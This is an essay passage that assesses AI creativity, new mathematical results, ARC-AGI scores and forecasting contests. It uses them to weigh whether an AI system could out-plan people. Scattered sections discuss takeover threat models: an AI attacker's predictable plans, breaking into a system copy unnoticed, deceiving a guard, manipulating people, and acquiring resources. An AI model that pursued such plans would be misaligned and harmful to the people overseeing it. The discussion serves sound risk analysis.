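In the usual test of divergent thinking, people have a few minutes to think of creative uses for an everyday object. For *Best Humans Still Outperform Artificial Intelligence in a Creative Divergent Thinking Task* (2023), Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, partly because many people offered some ordinary uses, but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots'.

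In a much larger study, *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with data from 100,000 people. The task was to name ten nouns with meanings as different from each other as possible, and a program measured the differences. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still.

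Neither test measures whether an idea is useful, but Chenglei Si and colleagues have studied this for research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), specialists in language processing rated ideas from a model and from other specialists without knowing which were which, and judged the model's ideas more novel. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of these ideas, chosen at random. Once reviewers saw the results, scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared.

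### Good ideas that are all alike

A model's ideas may each score well and still resemble one another. In the study with the ten nouns, GPT-4 put "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. Si and colleagues had their model produce 4,000 ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct.

Different models also give similar answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

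Training may be part of the cause. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that the people who rate a model's answers prefer familiar-sounding text, so the model learns to give the typical answer even when many others would do. When they asked for several stories or jokes, each with an estimate of its probability, instead of just one, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied with no loss of quality. This suggests that the models could already produce less typical ideas but seldom did so when asked for a single answer.

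If a model tends to produce the same plans, a defender could anticipate them by asking that model, or a similar one, what it would do. Suppose the defender has time to prepare for two plans. If human attackers choose evenly among 50 plans, those preparations will cover 4% of attacks. They will cover 80% if the attacker is a model that produces one of its two most common plans 80% of the time and the defender prepares for those two. The defender would need to know roughly what prompt the attacking model was given, though, because a different prompt might lead to different plans.

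An attacker who knows about the problem can also avoid it by having the model list 50 plans and picking one at random. That works only if enough of the plans are good, so the supply of good, improbable ideas matters most. The strongest evidence on that supply comes from mathematics.

### A faster way to solve 3-SAT

3-SAT is the problem of finding a set of yes-or-no choices that satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. For a party, one condition might be that Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cara comes. With n possible guests, there are 2ⁿ guest lists. Checking one list is quick, but finding one that satisfies every condition can take an extremely long time. The best earlier algorithms needed about 1.31ⁿ steps, so ten more guests meant roughly 15 times as much work.

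Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the hypothesis that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999. The hypothesis was that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, so each extra guest multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor. Many proofs that other problems are hard depended on this.

The new algorithm takes 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps. The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the multiplier for each extra guest approaches one and the hypothesis is false. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and wrote 14 million tokens, or fragments of words, in the process. Somebody presumably posed the question, and researchers later worked with Claude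 on the presentation.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, sets out what that idea was. The algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes, with an edge between every two nodes and a string of bits on every edge. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its edges. The number of solutions to the formula comes from

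Z = Σ W₁ × W₂ × … × W_K

where each W is the number from one node's table and the sum covers every way of filling in the edges. With S bits in total there are 2^S ways, far too many to add up one by one. An older method merges the tables two at a time in a well-chosen order, which for large networks takes at least about 2^(4S/9) steps.

The older method requires a single order that suits the whole network. Claude's algorithm instead splits the calculation into several easier ones, each with its own convenient order, then adds some and subtracts others to get the exact total. Similarly, 99 × 47 is easier to work out as 100 × 47 − 47. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

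Each extra level of repetition divides the cost per bit by about √2 but squares the number of nodes. Ten levels make the cost per bit 32 times smaller, but a network that starts with four nodes grows to 4^1024. The algorithm is therefore useless in practice. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, in the most favourable case it overtakes the best known algorithms for counting solutions only at about 2^420 conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility.

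The method's lack of practical use doesn't matter for a test of originality. Majdoddin checked whether it was an older method in another form. On networks of up to three nodes, it adds nothing to existing methods. With four nodes, it takes about N^3.93 steps, where N is the number of different strings an edge can carry, while the two older families of methods need at least N^4. The N^3.93 figure relies on very recent results about matrix multiplication, but the method does seem to be new.

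It draws on old mathematics. Majdoddin's four-node version uses the eight-square identity, an early nineteenth-century formula for multiplying two sums of eight squares. Anthropic's bibliography includes works on the octonions, the eight-dimensional numbers behind that identity. People also often come up with original ideas by borrowing a tool from a distant field.

Claude was also not the first to doubt the experts' assumptions. In the slides of an old talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, the computer scientist Ryan Williams said he believed that a stronger version of the hypothesis was false. He called this "the minority opinion" and said it had led him to many ideas he would otherwise have missed. People had already taken the lateral step of dropping the assumption, but they lacked an algorithm that justified it.

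The idea was also logical in hindsight, as de Bono required. Two computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which remains plausible, can replace the refuted one in many proofs.

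Two companies' models reached this result in the same month, apparently by different methods. Majdoddin finds that OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class of methods that includes Claude's.

### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe turns, its axis stays where it is. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation takes every point on the line to a point on the same line. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is a rule for moving its points that respects addition and scaling and never stretches lengths by more than a fixed factor.

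On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released Claude's proof that the answer is no. The proof takes five pages, which *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts with a century of research.

The proof consists of a counterexample, which is hard to build. For example, one rule moves every entry in an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. Any list that begins with zero still begins with zero afterwards, so those lists form an invariant subspace. A counterexample must have no such subspace. From any starting point except zero, it must be possible to get arbitrarily close to every point in the space by applying the rule repeatedly and combining the results.

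Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes Claude's rule as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. Shifts are among the most familiar objects in the field, so the new idea is the arrangement, which leaves no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples decades earlier in Banach spaces, which need not have angles, but nobody had found one in a Hilbert space. In 2023 Enflo, a leading expert, posted an argument that none exists there, so Claude's solution contradicts his published view.

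### Why cheap checking matters

Both proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For the invariant subspace problem, Go Check Yourself ran three separate checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, not the easier case of Banach spaces. A model that works with such a checker can find a proof even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. Anthropic reports that in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. A second attempt, with about 60 copies of the model working together, produced a partial result.

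The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026) that OpenAI tried a model on about 4,000 open problems in autumn 2026 and released 372 results. The model took an average of about three hours' computing for each problem it solved. A success rate of about 10% is remarkable for problems that whole communities of researchers had failed to solve, but about 90% of the attempts failed. Some of the results came without a Lean proof, and OpenAI had to retract one because of a sign error.

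One of the 372 was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem Dana Moshkovitz had worked on since about 2009. At first she thought the proof used "a completely new bizarre code" and read like the work of somebody on psychedelics. After studying it for about three weeks with colleagues and an AI model, she was giving talks explaining it. Her first reaction is good evidence that the idea was unexpected, because she knows the field well.

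These results refute the claim that a language model can produce only the expected answer. They are weaker evidence about subjects where answers are slow or expensive to check. The research ideas that Si and colleagues studied looked better than they were until people had spent months trying them out, and somebody would have had to try GPT-4's MacGyver plans to discover the impossible steps in them.

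A machine can safely test only some parts of a plan against people in advance. It can try thousands of ways to break into a copy of a computer system without anyone noticing. But it can't be sure that a guard will believe a story until someone tells it to him, and if he doesn't believe it, he will be more suspicious of the next one.

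## How do models cope with situations they have never met?

If Fletcher is right that computers need stable settings and plenty of data, a machine should do badly in a situation it has never met, while a person should cope. A machine planning against people would often meet such situations, if only because people change their defences once they suspect something. But this is difficult to test, because it is hard to find a situation that is really new to a language model.

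### Why novelty is hard to test

A model may have memorised the answer to a published puzzle, as with the candle problem. Test designers can keep new puzzles secret, but developers can still train models on similar ones. A developer with a few hundred sample puzzles can have a model write thousands more in the same style, solve them and train on the correct solutions. The secret puzzles are then new to the model only in their details, because it has already practised on many of the same kind.

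The AI researcher François Chollet has been working on this problem since 2019, when he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills instead of by the skills it already has. His series of benchmarks is called ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. Chollet and his colleagues define artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. He also co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

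The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of grid puzzles. The solver studies a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right.

Here is a made-up puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI-2. The solver must work out that a strip of small coloured shapes along the top of each grid is a key, and that each large grey shape below takes the colour of the small shape with the same number of holes. In the first example, the small shape with one hole is red and the one with two is green, so the large shapes with one hole turn red and those with two turn green. That example alone would also fit a rule that one hole always means red. The second example rules this out, because the small shape with one hole is blue and the large shapes with one hole turn blue. The test grid has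 a third key, with colours that neither example used.

People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). No system reported in the paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) scored above 3% on that benchmark in May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition reached 24%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. In a study mentioned in the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

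The competition results of 4 December 2026 show that solving unfamiliar puzzles no longer takes a giant model in a data centre. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). All the winning systems can run offline.

These scores may reveal little about how models handle novelty. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the benchmark's colour scheme. The technical report concludes that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material, whether or not anyone had put it there on purpose.

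### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small computer games. Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do, what the colours stand for or how to win.

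A made-up game shows what this is like. The first grid contains a blue square, a red patch, a corridor with a red bar across it, and a row of yellow cells along the bottom. The player presses a key and the blue square moves up, so the player presumably controls it. One yellow cell vanishes after that move and another after the next, so the yellow cells probably count the remaining moves. The red bar blocks the blue square until the square touches the red patch and turns red. The player learns the goal only when the square reaches the end of the corridor and the level finishes. The next level adds a green patch and a green bar, and a player who visits the patches in the wrong order runs out of moves.

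The real games have several levels like this, each combining lessons from the earlier ones. If an attempt ends in "game over", the player must restart the level, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that even the restart counts as an action. The designers set a limit that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though some opening levels are easier. In the first level of a game called ls20, for example, random play wins once in 355 tries.

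To keep the games unfamiliar, the foundation left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the designers deliberately made the others different. To test whether two games were too alike, they checked whether one program could solve both while being less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games probably shared too much.

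### How the score works

The score for a level compares the number of actions the player took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public play each game for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. It ranked those who finished a level by how few actions they used and took the middle person's count as the baseline, meaning the third of four or five. Because the ratio is squared, a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

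Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. Suppose an agent finishes four of the five:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
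| 4 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | did not finish | 0 | 0 |

The agent's score for the game is 6.42 / 15, or 42.8%. If it had also finished the last level in 40 actions, it would have scored 76.1%. Under a further rule, a player can't make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others, so an agent that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10 / 15, or 66.7%.

A score of 100% is much better than an average person would get. When the foundation says that humans can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, and the foundation discarded the sessions of people who rushed through without trying. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester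 scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 got 0.2%. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) explains that the foundation made the scoring more lenient in April by using the median person as the baseline instead of the second-best. That may have helped later models a little, but it can't explain much of what followed.

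| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps secret but has to send to the developers' servers during a test. The developers agree not to keep the games.

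In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It scored 99.9% despite the other 4% because a level can earn up to 115%, so very efficient levels make up for a few inefficient ones.

Astra used actions efficiently but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $20 a game at most. Astra did better and cost less when it reasoned more about each move. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% for $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and 38.6% for $48,000 at the medium setting. The medium setting cost more because the model made more moves, and each move costs money.

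Smaller and cheaper models are still poor at these games. In October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from examples somebody has chosen is evidently easier than deciding what to try in order to discover one. In the competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the winning team reached 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

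### Is memory part of the model?

The same Astra model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. People have disagreed since July about which figure describes the model's ability.

OpenAI started the argument after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so this limit leaves room for 42 grids at most. People take about 50 moves to finish one late level in a public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before a model reached the end.

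OpenAI then switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with these settings and its customers use the models that way, so a test without them measures a setup nobody would use.

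The foundation worries that people who have seen some of the games can build a harness suited to those games, so that its success reflects the builders' intelligence rather than the model's. In one example from the technical report, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation also wants to compare developers' models under identical conditions, and the human testers had no outside tools.

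That is a good argument against harnesses tuned to the games. It is a weaker argument against letting a model keep its memory, because a setting that preserves its reasoning contains no information about any game, and the human testers kept their memories too. According to the website Noqta, Chollet made a similar distinction, ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score and labels them separately.

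The two columns seem to measure different skills. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so its score depends partly on how well it takes notes. Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6.2 Astra under that condition. When the models keep their reasoning, the leading ones all score between 97% and 100%. Anyone using a model against other people would presumably leave its memory switched on, so the higher scores matter more for the objection.

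Some of the other perfect scores deserve less weight. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with a general-purpose harness that its researchers had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. But that score is for the public games, on which a program distributed by the foundation also scores 100% by replaying human moves.

### Rules in shorthand

The notes that Astra made while playing are the most interesting part of its results. It described how each game worked as a set of logical rules, and invented a shorthand for keeping track of the position and planning ahead. For the made-up game above, such notes might amount to this:

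- touch patch of colour c → square becomes c
- bar of colour c: passable only if square is c
- each move: −1 yellow; none left = game over

A player can use these three lines to work out a route through a level it has never seen, without trying anything. So a model can take fewer actions than a person, who may try a door just to see what happens.

Other researchers had already got models to play this way by building the method into the harness. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model first decides which cells form objects and what to track. It then writes a program that predicts the effect of each action, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and tests plans in it before acting. The 99% is for the public games, and was reached by replaying the games with weaker scores using a stronger model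 and keeping the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the first of Zeng's two parts, seeing what is in the grid, affects the score more than planning does. That would fit the miscounted mugs in Humanity's First Exam. The foundation disagrees in its technical report, because Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1% on a game it couldn't see. Seeing may matter more than planning in some games but not in others.

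The shorthand rules show that the claim that language models only match patterns is wrong about Astra, if matching patterns means choosing whatever usually comes next in familiar situations. Astra could not have learned from familiar situations what a red patch does in a game that nobody outside the foundation had seen. It had to form a guess, test it and write down the result in a form that applied to later levels. For each of these small worlds, Astra built the kind of world model that Marcus considers the key to general AI.

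A critic can still make a weaker claim, that models match patterns at a higher level. Astra's training text must have contained a lot about video games, where patches that unlock doors are common. OpenAI could also have trained it on thousands of home-made games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, much as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles, and a secret test set would not reveal that. In that case, Astra has learned how to discover the rules of small grid games. That skill is far more useful than knowing the rules of any one game, but it is narrower than being able to cope with any unfamiliar situation.

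A little evidence comes from outside the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than Astra, beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is only one success, and the game wasn't entirely new because it is the sequel to a popular one. But people rarely face anything entirely new either. A tourist who works out a foreign ticket machine, for example, has used other ticket machines.

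### What the games leave out

The foundation does not regard Astra as AGI. In its announcement, it points out that the games are small, that the same action in the same position always has the same result, and that each game has a definite goal. A piece may chase the player, but it follows fixed rules and never learns from the player's actions. The games don't involve a body that can slip or drop things, and nothing changes until the player moves. Most mistakes waste only a few actions, whereas in real life, someone who tries a stranger's door to see what happens may not be able to undo the consequences.

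The biggest simplification may be that the game has a definite goal. The player has to discover it, but the end of the level confirms that they have reached it. Someone who designs a logo or plans an advertising campaign gets no such confirmation, and the client may not know what a good result looks like until they see one.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers work of this kind. AI agents carry out real freelance projects, and the index measures how often the result is at least as good as the one a professional delivered. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put Fable 5.2 at 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra at only about 21%, even though Astra beat the median tester on nearly every level of a set of unfamiliar games.

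A score of 41.3% is closer to professional standard than it looks. If two freelancers are equally good and never tie, each will beat the other half the time, so a score of 50% would mean equal skill. With many ties, the score for equal skill would be higher.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Astra's two scores illustrate this. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gap arises because reasoning models do best in subjects where training gives exact feedback on whether they were right. A developer can generate a million maths problems with known answers overnight, but can't collect a million examples of work that satisfied a client that quickly.

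It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Scores on the open-ended side rose quickly, from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months.

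## Does planning against people require predicting them?

The pieces in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, so a player who has worked out the rules can foresee the result of every move. People are harder to predict because they change what they do when they suspect a plan. One common version of the objection is that this makes a world with people in it too unpredictable for a machine to simulate. This version assumes that a machine plans by simulating the world, much as AlphaGo plays a game forward in its search.

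This argument works only if people are hard to predict and planning against them depends on predicting them. The first claim has some merit, but the second is mostly wrong.

### The argument from chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that an AI system bound by the laws of physics could not predict everything, even with unlimited memory and computing power, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that any small uncertainty about their present state grows exponentially. For example, a detailed weather simulation is useful for a few days, but after about ten days it is less accurate than a forecast of the usual weather for the time of year.

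Heninger (2023) works through a simpler example, an idealised pinball table with three round bumpers. Each has a radius R, and the gaps between them have a width L. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d when it reaches a bumper. Because the bumper is curved, the ball hits it at a slightly different angle, off by at least d/R, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next bumper, its path is off by at least 2L/R × d. With a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, each bounce makes the error at least five times larger, so after N bounces:

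error ≥ 5ᴺ × d

If the starting error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents the starting error from being much smaller.

Better instruments don't help much. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only three or four bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds only about nine more bounces.

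Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour is probably unpredictable for the same reason, since single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond to what it said, and would find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much the chaos in neurons affects what people do.

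AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of scenario this argument rules out. An AI system confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because at some point the outcome would depend on something chaotic.

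### Planning without a long forecast

Few plans are like that story. Heninger himself explains that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the same point about weather. People try to forecast it, but they also find ways to handle whatever weather comes, such as building roofs.

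A planner can also correct a plan along the way. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time. If the planner can see when a step has failed and try it once more, each step has a 99% chance of working and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time, even though nobody has become better at predicting. But a second try isn't always possible, and a burglar who sets off an alarm, for example, may not get one.

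In a contest, a plan only has to be better than the opponent's. The Normandy landings of 1944 show this, and they show that chaos limits human planners as well as machines. The Allies had to prepare for months without knowing the weather. They chose a few days in early June when the moon and tides would suit them, since astronomers can calculate both years ahead, and kept later dates in reserve. When a storm approached, General Eisenhower postponed the landings by a day. His forecasters then saw a short break coming, and he went ahead on 6 June. The Germans expected the bad weather to keep the Allies away, and Field Marshal Rommel, who was in charge of defending the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. Nobody could have predicted that week's weather in April, but the Allies only needed to forecast it slightly further ahead than the Germans did.

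Sometimes a planner doesn't have to predict the opponent. A traditional chess program looks for a move that turns out well against every reply, including the best one, so it doesn't need to guess which reply a particular player will choose. Outside games, a plan can rarely cover every response, but it can often cover the likely ones.

Chaos is a more serious obstacle to plans that require steady control of something unpredictable. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson points out that a chaotic system stops doing what you want once you lose contact with it. If human minds are like that, a manipulator would have to keep talking to its victim, and cutting off contact would be a good defence.

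### Engineers and chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the idea of chaos to strategy. They accept that AI will surpass people at much technical work, including hacking. But because they expect people to have AI too, they consider a contest between an AI system with long-term goals of its own and people who use AI for short-term tasks. They imagine two rival companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI.

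Barak and Edelman define a short-term task as one whose result can be judged on its own merits, such as a computer program or a bridge design. The value of a long-term strategy becomes clear only years after someone adopts it. They argue that extra intelligence helps much less with strategy, because beyond a certain time horizon even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. A company run by AI would then have little advantage over one run by a human.

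They also think that long-term planning is hard to learn by trial and error. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a ten-step plan reaches its goal about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step plan only 0.6% of the time. A machine rewarded only at the end would rarely succeed, so it would have few successes to learn from. AlphaGo could get around this problem by playing millions of games, but nobody can practice running a company that many times.

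Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average on cognitive ability, compared with about 0.85 for those who became chief executives of large companies and 0.6 for those who became mayors. Barak and Edelman argue that if intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, we would expect leaders to have the highest scores.

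This is poor evidence for their conclusion. Companies also choose chief executives for charisma, contacts and experience, and a board that wants all of these can't also insist on the highest test score. In the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence matters little at the top. We may also learn little from differences between people about a machine that differs from all of them by much more than they differ from each other. In the comments on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Edelman agreed that the point about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay.

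An Alignment Forum reply to *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* makes a deeper objection, that an early lead in money or technology doesn't fade the way the effects of today's weather do. The weather varies within limits, but money and technology can keep growing. For example, if two companies start at the same size and one grows by an average of 7% a year and the other by 5%, the first will be about 76% larger after 30 years, even if nobody could have predicted either company's growth in any single year. A strategy of steadily acquiring resources therefore doesn't require a detailed forecast of what will happen in year 20.

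AI Impacts takes the chaos argument seriously but rejects the conclusion. It seems right to think that Barak and Edelman have shown that an AI system's advantage in strategy may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

### A prediction from 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that machines easily beat people at chess because speed matters there, but that speed is irrelevant to most real tasks. They think chance decides so much of the outcome in some areas that people already perform close to the best possible level. They call the error that no forecaster can remove "irreducible error".

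In one such area, forecasting geopolitical events like elections, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about another, persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The wording is narrower than many summaries of it. An AI system that matched or slightly beat the best forecasters would not refute the first half. Refuting the second half would take more than an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions, because changing an opinion requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier persuasion tests for this reason, noting that even the tests that did require a sacrifice asked only for something like giving a £20 bonus to charity. They also admit that they haven't settled how much allowance to make for known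 human weaknesses, such as limited patience. This could matter a good deal, since a machine that never tires of a conversation might persuade people through patience alone.

### Forecasters against machines

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a tournament that tests the first half of the prediction fairly directly. In the spring 2026 round, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 questions that AI bots also answered. One asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March, and another asked for the average price of petrol in the United States in April. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers combined the professionals' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten best bots, which they had selected by their results on other questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it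 with one another. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

The score for each question compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability of yes / professionals' probability of yes)

The scoring rule heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. For example, suppose the bots said 80% and the professionals said 60%. If the answer turns out to be yes, the bots gain about 29 points. If it turns out to be no, they lose about 69 points, because they gave the right answer 20% and the professionals gave it 40%.

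The table shows the bots' average score in each round, from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer on a question where the professionals assigned it 50%.

| Round | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
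| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. So was their lead in spring, when the margin of error ran from about 5 points in the professionals' favor to about 2 in the bots' favor. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

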